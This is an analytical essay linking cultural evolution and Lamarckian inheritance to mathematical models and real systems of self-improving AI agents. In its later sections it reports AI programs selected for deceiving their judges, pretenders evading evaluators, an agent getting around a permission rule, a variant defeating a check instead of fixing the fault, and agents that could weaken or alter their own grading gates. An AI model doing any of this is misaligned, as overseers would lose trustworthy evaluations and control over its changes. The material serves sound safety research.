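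Guided variation also avoids Fleeming Jenkin's objection to Darwin, that blending destroys variation. Culture often blends, because many cultural traits are matters of degree. Mesoudi's example in *Model 8* is the length of a handaxe. If each learner averages two randomly chosen teachers, the variance halves every generation, and after ten generations less than 0.1% of it remains unless something adds more. That would leave selection with little to act on, but averaging doesn't shift the mean, so guided variation works as well as it would without blending.

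### Whether culture is Lamarckian

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought human culture was Lamarckian, because people pass useful discoveries directly to the next generation by writing and teaching. McGettigan quotes the passage in *Evolution 2.0*. In *Dismantling Lamarckism*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) list Herbert Simon and Friedrich Hayek among the many social scientists who have used the label, and then argue against it.

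Whether culture inherits acquired traits depends on what you count as its heritable record. The philosopher David Hull counted ideas. If ideas are like genes, then picking up an idea is like receiving a gene, and no trait has been made heritable. Hull compared the process to infection. Hodgson, in *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, adds that a dog can catch fleas and give them to another dog, but no biologist would call the fleas an inherited trait.

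Hodgson and Knudsen prefer to treat people's habits as the record and their behavior as the counterpart of the body. Write-back does then occur, because practice turns behavior into habit. But an apprentice can only watch what the potter does, and would learn the same thing whether or not the potter's new technique had become a habit. Hodgson therefore calls the Lamarckian label "misleading rather than strictly wrong."

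This argument is good for skills that people learn by watching, but much weaker for skills they write down. Suppose the potter records the amount of sand in a notebook, corrects the figure after a bad firing, and leaves the notebook to the apprentice. The apprentice benefits only because the potter entered the correction. Hodgson and Knudsen would say that copying a written procedure is just copying the record. But the potter changed the record because of what happened when using it, which is write-back in the ordinary sense. An engineer who copies an agent's edited code is in the same position as the apprentice.

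Kronfeldner (2005), in *Darwinism, Memes, and Creativity*, objects on different grounds, arguing that cultural change is guided by selection rather than by inheritance. People think of several things to try, reject most of them, and teach what is left, so selection happens in somebody's head before a practice enters the culture. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis spent years testing wrong ideas about childbed fever before finding that doctors could prevent it by washing their hands. Lamarck's theory required no such selection, because he expected all animals in the same conditions to respond in the same useful way.

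Kronfeldner's objection leaves open how blind new ideas are. The philosopher Paul Thagard pointed out that people are more likely to have a useful idea while they are working on the problem it solves, whereas useful mutations don't become more likely when an organism needs them. Either way, people pass on useful changes they acquire to their successors, which is enough to make culture a test of whether lineages that inherit acquired traits last.

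### Skills that accumulate

Psychologists have reproduced the process in transmission chains, in which each participant learns from earlier ones and then serves as a model for later ones. In 2008 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen set up chains of ten people who built paper planes or spaghetti towers. Each person had a few minutes to watch others and a few to build. Later in the chains, the planes flew farther and the towers were taller.

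Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues ran a longer version in 2014, with ten generations of five people learning to use image-editing software. Learners saw the work of either one person or all five people from the previous generation. By the tenth generation, the least skilled person in the five-person condition did better than the most skilled person in the one-person condition. When the team instead began with people trained to tie a set of climbing knots, skill declined over the generations, but less when learners had five people to learn from.

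Improvement doesn't require much understanding. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked 28 chains of five people to make a wheel roll down a track faster by moving four weights along its spokes. The wheels sped up over the generations, but later participants were no better than the first at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In half the chains, people could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. The inherited theories were usually wrong or incomplete, and they narrowed what the next person tried.

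These experiments show that acquired improvements can build up over several generations without the process breaking down. Because they run for only an hour or two and use simple scores, they can't show how long a culture lasts.

### Rogers's paradox

Copying can also spread without benefiting a population. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, proved this for an imaginary animal called the snerdwump. Its environment has two states, and a different behavior is right in each. Some snerdwumps learn the right behavior for themselves, which takes effort or risk. The rest copy a random member of the previous generation.

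Suppose an animal has a fitness of 2 if it behaves rightly and 0 if it doesn't, and that finding out for itself reduces its fitness by 0.4, to 1.6. In one generation out of ten something disturbs the environment, after which either state is equally likely. If copying is free and a share *p* of the animals copy, a copier's average fitness is

1 + 0.9(1 − *p*) / (1 − 0.9*p*)

The first copier has a fitness of 1.9, because everyone it could copy has just checked the environment, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more copiers copy other copiers, and their information is older. When five-sixths of the population copies, a copier's fitness has fallen to 1.6 and copying stops spreading. Average fitness is then the same as it was before copying existed. If everybody copied, nobody would check the environment, and fitness would drop to 1, the same as guessing.

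This seems to clash with the success of human culture. Rogers listed features missing from the model that might explain the difference. His snerdwumps don't prefer successful models or useful behaviors, don't improve what they copy, and don't choose how to learn based on how good their information is.

Adding one of these can remove the paradox, because what hurts the snerdwumps is inheriting behavior that nobody has tested recently. Suppose each animal copies first, checks whether the behavior works, and learns for itself only if it doesn't. If every animal does this and checking doesn't lower fitness, the whole previous generation ended up with the right behavior, so a copied behavior is wrong only when the environment has just switched, which happens 5% of the time. Average fitness rises to 2 − 0.05 × 0.4, or 1.98. *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* likewise finds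 that social learning raises a population's fitness when individuals combine it with their own learning.

### The dispute over Tasmania

A population can also lose skills because learners copy them badly. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled this in 2004. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and most fall short, but a few do better than their model through luck or insight. The average skill changes in each generation by

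−*α* + *β*(ln *N* + 0.577)

Here *α* is how far a typical learner falls short of the person being copied, *β* is how much learners' results vary, and *N* is the number of learners. Mesoudi notes in *Model 9* that *N* counts only people who could have the skill, which excludes infants, for example. With more learners, it is more likely that someone will surpass the person they copy. If *α* is seven times *β*, a population needs about 620 learners to keep the skill from declining. If *α* is nine times *β*, it needs about 4,550. A small population can therefore lose difficult skills while keeping simple ones.

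Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, and they had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones at older Tasmanian sites but hardly any from the last 3,000 years or so. Henrich argued that the more difficult crafts were lost because the island had too few learners to keep them up.

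Critics doubt both the model and the example. The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that people don't all copy the single best practitioner, and argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on the risks of their environment than on the size of their population. The Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals and other game were better food for the effort. Krist Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2016 and concluded that population size doesn't explain past changes in cultural complexity. But when Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies in 2010, they found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones.

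The mechanism is plausible, and the knot-tying experiment shows something like it, but Tasmania is weak evidence that it mattered much in history. Even if Henrich is right, the Tasmanians lost some crafts but went on living there for thousands of years, until colonists killed or displaced most of them. The loss also comes from inaccurate copying. In Walker's interview *How Ice Age Climate Chaos Made Humans Cultural Animals*, Boyd says that early humans' technologies could appear, last for a while and vanish if learners made enough errors. Software files don't have this problem because computers copy them exactly, although models trained on other models' output can degrade.

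### Harmful practices that spread

Some practices spread although they harm the people who adopt them. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea used to eat their dead as a mark of respect, and this transmitted kuru, a fatal brain disease. Symptoms took years, sometimes decades, to appear, so people could not learn the cause from experience, and many Fore blamed sorcery. The epidemic faded only after the practice stopped in the mid-twentieth century.

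Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, even though everybody could see the damage. They expected men to reject a bride with natural feet, so a family that stopped alone would have put its daughter at a disadvantage. Reformers eventually got groups of families to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

In both cases, the *H* of the guided variation model was in the wrong place. The Fore couldn't see the result that mattered, and the Chinese families could see it but judged by a standard that other families set. Neither practice destroyed the people who followed it, but both lasted for generations, and more learning of the same kind would not have ended them.

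### What has kept culture working

Having many learners also helps in ways that Henrich's model does not cover. Thousands of potters can try thousands of changes, and a bad change ruins only a few pots. Neighboring groups do things differently, so a mistake seldom reaches everybody at once.

Much of the correction comes from physical results. Badly made pots crack whatever the potter believes about sand. Culture tends to do best where results are quick and visible, as in pottery, and worst where they are slow or ambiguous, as with kuru.

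People also choose whom to copy. Henrich (2001) examined how farmers in two Iowa communities took up hybrid corn. Adoption began slowly, sped up and then leveled off, as one would expect if farmers were copying neighbors who had done well. If each farmer had decided from independent trials alone, adoption should have been fastest at the start and then tailed off. The observed pattern could also arise if some farmers needed more convincing than others, so it isn't proof of copying.

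In culture, older versions also survive. Kronfeldner points out that people can go back to an earlier stage of a development, or take one part of it and ignore the rest, which natural selection can't do. In the early 1970s the Chinese chemist Tu Youyou kept getting poor results when she tried to extract a malaria drug from sweet wormwood. A fourth-century medical handbook recommended soaking the plant in cold water. This suggested to her that heat was destroying the active ingredient, and extracting it at a lower temperature worked.

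Hodgson and Knudsen explain that such reserves matter because write-back that adjusted the whole record to present conditions would overwrite what suited past ones. Villagers could similarly forget what to do in a drought if they taught their children only what the last ten mild years had required.

### The learning machinery that culture left alone

Culture has changed what people know far faster than it has changed the brains they learn with. Mullon and Lehmann describe how the rules by which people learn are partly genetic, and culture can influence those genes by affecting who survives and has children. This is ordinary natural selection, which is slow. Dairy farming, for instance, favored genes that let adults digest milk, but those genes took thousands of years to become common. Rogers's model likewise assumes that genes for learning change much more slowly than what people learn.

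People invented writing, schools and the scientific method, which then changed how people learn. This is a real case of culture improving the people who improve it. But every child still has to learn these things with a brain that culture has barely altered, and a generation that learned nothing from its parents would still be born with the same curiosity and the same ability to pick up a language. Culture also cannot easily switch off pain or sickness, which signal that something is wrong.

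Culture is therefore a good precedent for an AI agent that builds up notes, tools and tested procedures while its underlying model stays the same. It is a much poorer precedent for a system that edits its own weights, learning algorithm or evaluator. When a culture went wrong, the next generation was still born with the ability to notice the errors, whereas a system that damaged its own ability to notice errors would pass on the damage.

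## Mathematical models of AI lineages that redesign themselves

No AI lineage has run for long enough to show what happens when a lineage redesigns its own means of learning, and human culture can't show this either. Two mathematical models from 2026 give some idea of what to expect. Lo and Zhao calculate how quickly different kinds of lineage adapt after their environment changes. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asks whether lineages that design their own successors improve at all.

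### Growth regret

In Lo and Zhao's model, each individual takes one of two actions, and only one succeeds in any generation. Individuals that chose it have *m* offspring, and the others have none. The successful action is the same for everyone, so a single chance event in each generation affects the whole lineage.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which one action succeeds in 80% of generations and another succeeds in the remaining 20%. If every member of a lineage takes the first action, the lineage dies out the first time the second one succeeds. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its members take the first action and 20% take the second, even though its members then succeed only 68% of the time on average (0.8² + 0.2²). This result assumes that the same action succeeds for every member in a given generation and that members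 who fail leave no offspring. The best split can differ if either assumption is relaxed.

If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, and a fraction *f* of the lineage takes it, the average logarithm of growth per generation is

ln *m* + *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by having any other *f* its growth regret:

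*R* = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

The formula is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For each outcome, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the one the lineage is acting on. It then averages these logarithms, weighted by the true probabilities. The result is zero only if the two sets match. When they are close, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between *f* and *p*, so halving the gap cuts regret to about a quarter.

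In Lo and Zhao's main example, *p* changes permanently from 0.40 to 0.60. A lineage still acting on 0.40 has a regret of 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6), or about 0.081, so it falls about 8% further behind a lineage that acts on 0.60 each generation.

### How fast each kind of lineage adapts

When the change occurs, one individual in 10,000 already belongs to an adapted lineage, which acts on 0.60, while the rest act on 0.40. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt.

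With selection alone, no lineage changes its behavior, so the population adapts only as the adapted lineage replaces the others. Its ratio to the others grows by an average factor of *e*^Δ per generation, where Δ is the others' regret, 0.081. The adapted lineage takes about ln(9,999)/0.081, or 114, generations to reach half the population and another 27 to reach 90%. By then the population's average behavior has moved nine-tenths of the way to the adapted lineage's, which leaves about 1% of the original regret.

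With inherited learning, the maladapted lineage also closes a fraction *λ* of its remaining gap in each generation and passes on the result. After *t* generations, the gap is (1 − *λ*)ᵗ times its original size.

Lo and Zhao's third kind of lineage, which they call agent-directed, also searches by trying *n* variants of itself in each generation. Each variant closes a random share of the remaining gap, up to *ρ*, and an evaluator keeps the best one before learning begins. The gain from search, *G*, is the average of −ln(1 − *ρU*), where *U* is the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1.

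| How the population adapts | Long-run rate at which regret falls | Rate in the example | Generations to cut regret to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 0.162 | About 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning, *λ* = 0.10 | −2 ln(1 − *λ*) | 0.211 | About 22 |
| Selection, inherited learning and search, with one variant and *ρ* = 0.5 | −2 ln(1 − *λ*) + 2*G* | 0.824 | About 6.2 |

The factors of 2 appear because regret depends on the square of the gap. Selection and learning have fairly similar long-run rates, but selection takes much longer because a rare lineage must first become common. If no adapted individual existed at the start, selection alone would never succeed, since the model has no mutation. Learning would still take about 22 generations.

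Learning reduces regret faster than selection in the long run only if *λ* is greater than 1 − *e*^(−Δ), which is 0.078 in this example. With *λ* at 0.01, a population with inherited learning takes 223 generations to cut its regret to 1%, compared with 145 for selection alone. Slow learning improves the maladapted lineage slightly, which weakens selection against it without making it well adapted. Even so, the population that learns is better off for most of that time because it starts improving immediately.

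Trying more variants per generation always helps, but each additional variant helps less. Trying ten cut the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9, and no number of variants could close more than half of the remaining gap in one round of search. If each variant adds 5% to the cost of a generation, the cheapest number to try is five. It would be nine if a single variant could close the whole gap, and three if it could close only a fifth. An agent that minimizes cost therefore searches less on harder problems.

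Lo and Zhao's ranking depends on an environment that changes once and then keeps the same odds forever, the conditions that suit inherited learning best. If the odds kept changing, inherited learning's advantage over selection alone would probably shrink and might disappear.

### When the evaluator is wrong

The times above are for search and learning that aim at the right behavior. Lo and Zhao also work out what happens if they aim at a wrong target while success still depends on the true odds.

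Suppose the target is 0.55 when 0.60 is right. The agent approaches 0.55 just as quickly as it would have approached 0.60, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. By the evaluator's measure it keeps improving. Its real regret falls from 0.081 to

0.6 ln(0.60/0.55) + 0.4 ln(0.40/0.45) ≈ 0.0051

and stays there, however much more it searches.

Only selection on real outcomes can remove the rest. The adapted lineage still acts on 0.60, so it has an advantage of 0.0051 per generation and eventually takes over. In the long run, the population's regret falls at a rate of 2 × 0.0051, or about 0.010 per generation, a half-life of about 68 generations. With the settings in the table, the agent approaches the wrong target about 80 times as fast.

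Even that half-life applies only once the adapted lineage is common. Starting from one individual in 10,000, the lineage needs about 1,800 generations to reach half the population. This takes 75 days if each generation is an hour-long edit to an agent's code, or 900 years if each is a new model produced every six months.

Larger errors disappear sooner. With a target of 0.30, the agent's regret would rise to 0.19, and the adapted lineage would make up half the population after about 50 generations. Selection is slowest to remove errors that hardly affect growth, and some of those may matter a lot to people. For instance, a slightly dishonest AI system might lose almost no customers.

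The correction also happens only if an adapted lineage has survived. If every developer used the same faulty evaluator, or if one lineage had already displaced the others, regret would stay at 0.0051 permanently. People could repair the evaluator, which the model leaves out, but they would need some other measure to notice the fault. Branwen argues for keeping a slow outer loop for the same reason, and Lo and Zhao's model shows how slow that loop can be.

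### A one-way tree of designs

Lo and Zhao assume that every attempt moves toward the target, but Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, doesn't assume that redesign helps. In Harris's model, AI programs propose their own successors, and humans decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants. That amount is the program's fitness. Humans don't control the proposals, which depend only on the program making them.

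The possible designs form a tree in which each program branches into its possible successors and no lineage returns to an earlier design. Harris chose this structure because one round of redesign could change almost everything about a program, and there are so many possible programs that a lineage would hardly ever produce the same one twice.

DNA mutations are different because they are mostly small, and a later mutation can reverse an earlier one. Populations therefore tend to settle into a balance between mutation and selection. Even then, the fittest type doesn't always outcompete the others. Suppose a typical mutation moves each trait by a tenth of the width of a broad peak in fitness, but by half the width of a narrow one. With ten traits, Harris's formula implies that the narrow peak must be about seven times as high for its population to grow as fast, because mutations move so many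 of its offspring away from the peak. Experiments with viruses support this effect, which biologists call "survival of the flattest".

In the one-way tree, fitness need not reach a balance and can fall to zero. In the simplest case, each program proposes only one successor, which is half as fit. The humans can't prevent the decline by choosing well, because they have no better successor to choose.

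This result weakly supports the case for a warning. It shows that selection by attentive humans doesn't guarantee improvement, but Harris builds decline into the example to prove that it is possible, and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

### The lineage exponent

A program's long-run success depends more on its descendants than on its own fitness. Harris measures this success with the lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which the program's line of descendants grows each generation. The average is a geometric mean because growth compounds across generations.

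Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line has 3 programs and B's has 1. After ten generations, A's line still has 3 and B's has 512. A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2.

A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because anything the descendant's line achieves also counts toward the ancestor's. Harris illustrates the effect of this limit with a tree in which every program has two successors, one better and one worse. The first program has a fitness of 1. The first step adds or subtracts 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. A line that always takes the better branch approaches a fitness of 2. A line that starts with the worse branch drops to 1/2 and can't rise above 1, even if every later step is a gain. Its share of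 the population therefore shrinks toward zero, as does the share of every line that has ever taken a worse branch.

Some engineers already rate self-modifying agents by how well their descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses this method because an agent's own test score is a poor predictor of how well it can improve itself.

### Locked copies

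Harris then looks for conditions that would make fitness rise. One is that at least a fraction *η* of each program's successors are as fit as it is. Long-run growth is then at least *η* times the highest fitness the lineage can reach. If *η* is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 10, this lower bound is only 1, and average fitness can keep rising and falling.

A stronger condition, which Harris calls *η*-locking, requires at least a fraction *η* of each program's successors to be locked copies, which have the same fitness as the original and only ever produce more copies of themselves. If reachable fitness has an upper limit, this condition is enough for the population's average fitness to approach that limit, even if most redesigns are harmful.

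To see why, suppose the limit is 10, *η* is 0.1, and some program reaches a fitness of 9.5. Its locked copies multiply by 9.5 in every generation. Locked lines fitter than 9.4 then outgrow the rest of the population. Programs with a fitness of 9.4 or less multiply by at most 9.4. Unlocked programs above 9.4 lose a tenth of their successors to the fitter locked lines, so their remaining successors multiply by at most 0.9 × 10, or 9. The same reasoning works for any cutoff between 9 and 10.

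The theorem doesn't give the time this takes. A line that multiplies by 9.5 each generation needs about 65 generations to double its size relative to one that multiplies by 9.4.

Harris also proves that locked copies eventually make up nearly the whole population. The condition that makes self-redesign safe therefore leaves almost every program unable to redesign itself, while a shrinking share continues to experiment. The separation of germline and body has a similar effect.

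If fitness has no upper limit, locking is not enough. A new program can be so fit that its successors far outnumber all the older locked copies, and most of those successors can be useless. Average fitness may become enormous while a large share of the population has a fitness of zero. That would be dangerous if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe. Even with an upper limit, a high average wouldn't rule out a catastrophe.

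### Selection for deception

High fitness means only that humans give a program's descendants plenty of computing power. Harris considers programs that can gain fitness by being capable or by deceiving the people who judge them. Suppose capability can add up to 8 to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. Under locking, average fitness approaches 10, which requires both contributions to approach their maximum. Selection therefore produces programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

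The model assumes that the two contributions are additive and that programs inherit them independently. If deception took effort away from real work, selection might favor less of it. Harris suggests basing rewards on objective automated tests instead of human judgment. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by deceiving people.

Punishing bad behavior more harshly can also backfire. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models evaluators who misjudge 10% of the systems they assess and cut the reproduction of any system they judge to be selfish. In its example, behaving well reduces a system's offspring by 10%, while pretending to behave well reduces them by 15% but always fools the evaluators. Well-behaved systems reproduce most only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56% of a system's offspring. Openly selfish systems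 do better below that range, and pretenders do better above it because evaluators sometimes punish honest systems by mistake but never catch pretenders. By the same formula, cutting the error rate to 5% would remove the upper limit, so in this model better evaluation does more good than harsher penalties.

### Which assumptions to doubt

Someone who takes the rarity of Lamarckian inheritance as a warning might start with Harris's faithful copies. In biology, copying errors can undo selection. *Stochastic Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model* (2025) describes the error threshold, the error rate above which the fittest type is no longer the most numerous. If the best type has *s* times the average number of offspring and must copy *L* symbols, each with a chance *μ* of error, it holds its place only if

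*s*(1 − *μ*)ᴸ > 1

With twice the average number of offspring and a billion bits to copy, the error rate per bit must be below about 7 in 10 billion. Computers can easily achieve this by checking each copy against the original.

The mathematician John von Neumann thought that machines below some critical level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) suggest that self-improving AI faces a similar threshold, and that crossing it may require a system to have an adequate description of its own workings. This requirement could limit redesign, but it doesn't apply to making a locked copy, which takes only a file and a computer that can copy it.

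A redesigned program might stop proposing locked copies, but developers can save old versions themselves. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), a system of coding agents that edit their own code, archives every agent it has discovered. A saved copy is less certain to keep its fitness. Harris gives each program a fixed fitness, but a model that was the best of its year may attract few users two years later. It would still be useful as a fallback.

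Lo and Zhao's assumption that learning always moves toward its target is more doubtful, because their lineage moves directly toward the true odds, which no real lineage can observe. Suppose it observed only which action had just succeeded, and moved a tenth of the way toward always taking that action. It would keep fluctuating around 0.60, and its average regret would level off at about a third of the starting value. Steps of one-hundredth would reduce this to about 3%, but learning would then be slower than selection. Developers can run thousands of tests in each generation, so this noise is less of a problem for AI than for animals.

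A defender of the warning should reject the assumption that redesign never damages the learning rule. Lo and Zhao keep *λ*, the reach of search and the evaluator constant. Because the improver never changes, Lo and Zhao's agent isn't recursively self-improving by Liu and colleagues' definition. Real systems are starting to go further, and the agents in *Hyperagents* (2026) can edit the procedure they use to propose edits.

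Suppose *λ* starts at 0.10 and each generation's edits change it. If they weaken it by 10%, the lineage closes only about 64% of the gap, however long it runs, and is left with about 13% of its original regret. If they strengthen it by 10%, regret falls to 1% in about 12 generations, compared with 22 when *λ* is constant. The model doesn't establish which case is more likely.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, identify one way that edits that look like improvements can damage learning. For example, a system that fits a curve to data might add another bend whenever that improves the fit. But a curve with enough bends can pass through any set of points, including pure noise, so a good fit eventually stops being evidence that the curve will predict new data. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps a general guarantee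 of learning from limited data if and only if there is a fixed limit on how flexible its edits can ever make it. The guarantee has to hold for every possible pattern of data, so a learner that loses it may still learn in practice.

One proposal is to accept an edit only if it improves results on separate test data by a set margin and keeps the system within a fixed limit on flexibility. With high probability, every accepted edit then brings a real improvement. If each edit must reduce the true error rate by at least one percentage point, and the rate can fall from 30% to 10% at best, the system can accept at most 20 edits.

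This works only if the system can't weaken the gates. An agent that gains by passing the gates may also gain by loosening them, so the gates need protection, and that protection needs protection too. Wang and colleagues say they haven't fully solved this problem. Their options are to make the gates unchangeable, enforce them from outside, or require every edit to a gate to preserve the same limit on flexibility.

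## AI systems that rewrite their own code

Several AI systems now run loops like the ones in these models, and most prevent the agent from changing the gate. Their heritable record is the source code of the harness around an AI model. The model's weights stay fixed, so any gain comes from using the same model better.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can write such proofs for a practical AI agent, so the *Darwin Gödel Machine* tests each change instead. It started with one simple coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them whole. Each round had four steps:

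1. The program picks an agent from its archive at random, favoring agents with high scores and few working offspring. An agent that solves half its test tasks and has nine working offspring is about as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth and has none.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the agent failed and describes one general improvement. The agent then makes that change in a copy of its own code.
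3. The new agent tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140.
4. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The program discards the others.

A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, up from 20% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A programmer might have made the same useful changes. For example, one change let the editing tool replace a single piece of text, and another had the agent make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best.

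Some of the gains carried over to other tests and models. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot. Its harness also raised the SWE-bench score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%. But the harness that evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

The researchers also tested versions with parts removed. The Polyglot scores below come from a smaller set of tasks, and the last column shows SWE-bench scores.

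| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 41 of 80 |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 26 of 80 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 26 of 80 |
| Always edits the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not given |

Removing the archive did the most harm, because one poor change then became the starting point for all later ones. The archive also kept agents that looked unpromising. In the line leading to the best agent, the agents at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents before later ones recovered.

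The agents could not edit the benchmark or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The researchers left those rules fixed because letting them evolve too might have taken far more computing power.

### AIDE²

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, rewrites an agent that does AI research, such as training models or designing algorithms. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the agent works on a task, guided by a public score, until it has used up a fixed budget, and then submits one solution. In the outer loop, another agent, which Weco's engineers had developed over two years, rewrites the inner agent's code. The program grades each rewritten agent on private data and keeps the rewrite only if it beats the best grade so far. Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't improve its grade by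 using more resources.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the program accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of the engineers' own agent. Two other full runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The team then compared the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in choosing the rewrites. Higher is better in every column.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (programming contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | FML-Bench (research code) |
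|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| After step 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| After step 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Engineers' agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

Most of the gain came in the first half of the run. After step 47, only the programming contest score rose by more than its margin of error.

A better harness can also matter less when the model is stronger. On the machine learning tasks, Claude Fable 5 did about equally well with the original harness and the final one. In programming contests, however, the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash with the final harness beat the much stronger Fable 5 with the original one, by 1,858 to 1,796.

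### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve edits other programs rather than its own code, but some of those programs help train the Gemini models it runs on. Gemini proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and a database of earlier programs supplies examples for the next proposals. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made an important matrix calculation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The system also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

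This is a complete loop, since a model helped to speed up the training of its own successors, but the measured effect is small. If the calculation now takes 1/1.23 of its former time, it used to take up about

0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 5%

of training. Even an infinitely fast version would therefore save only 5%. If every new model found another 1% saving, halving the training time would take 69 models.

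AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers built one of the system's circuits into the next generation of chips, and that the system found better rules for managing a cache in two days, a job that had previously taken people months.

The company now describes much larger effects. Faridi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* that Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a significant factor in the lab's improved position. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. An executive's account is weaker evidence than a measured speed-up, but it points in the same direction as Anthropic's figures.

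### Finding what to change

A coding agent can write an improvement into its own code more easily than a blacksmith's body could write stronger arms into the DNA it passes on, because the agent can read both its program and the logs of its failures. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents needed a better editing tool, the code to change was in a single file.

Reading the record helps a lot. All 17 accidental mutations in Hintze's self-copying program were lethal, while about half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's deliberate changes left an agent that could still edit code. But knowing what to change doesn't guarantee a good change. Different attempts at the same editing tool led to very different scores.

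AIDE²'s outer agent had similar trouble. It often proposed established techniques from the research literature, such as having several solutions vote on an answer. The program never kept a voting method, apparently because the extra model calls used money that could have paid for more search. Most of the changes these systems propose don't help, even though they are informed guesses.

### Catching bad changes

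An agent that can no longer edit code fails at once, so the worst changes are easy to catch. Subtler harm gets through if the test doesn't measure it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* gives the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission rule, scores well and saves the trick as a reusable skill. A test that rewards finished tasks and ignores permissions will keep favoring that agent's descendants. In an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one variant raised its score by defeating a check instead of fixing the fault. Lo and Zhao show in their model of wrong evaluators that more search makes such problems worse.

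AIDE² shows how much a hidden test can help. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the best agent on the public score. A program that relied on the public score alone might have kept them.

Chance can also let a bad change through. Suppose all 99 rewrites were as good as the original, and luck gave their grades a standard deviation of 0.01. The one with the highest grade would still appear about 0.025 better than the original, which is a third of AIDE²'s reported gain. The results on the four separate benchmarks show that luck can't explain all of the improvement. But Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single lucky grade can derail the search, because the rewrite that received it becomes the starting point for the next ones.

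The team also checked whether the agents had become more likely to cheat by having them speed up small programs for graphics chips, then running those programs inside real training jobs. They counted a case as cheating if the program crashed there or lost more than half of the speed-up it had shown in isolation. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. This is only modest evidence against the idea that safeguards decay as capability grows, because there were 38 cases and the final agent cheated in about three fewer than the engineers' agent.

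AIDE²'s private test wasn't completely isolated from the agent, either. One scoring script crashed on all its cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. The patch fixed a real bug, but an agent that can change how it is graded might also be able to corrupt the results.

### Going back to an earlier version

Unlike an animal lineage, these systems can restore an old version by copying its files. The Darwin Gödel Machine can branch from any agent in its archive, and AIDE² keeps its best agent until a rewrite beats it.

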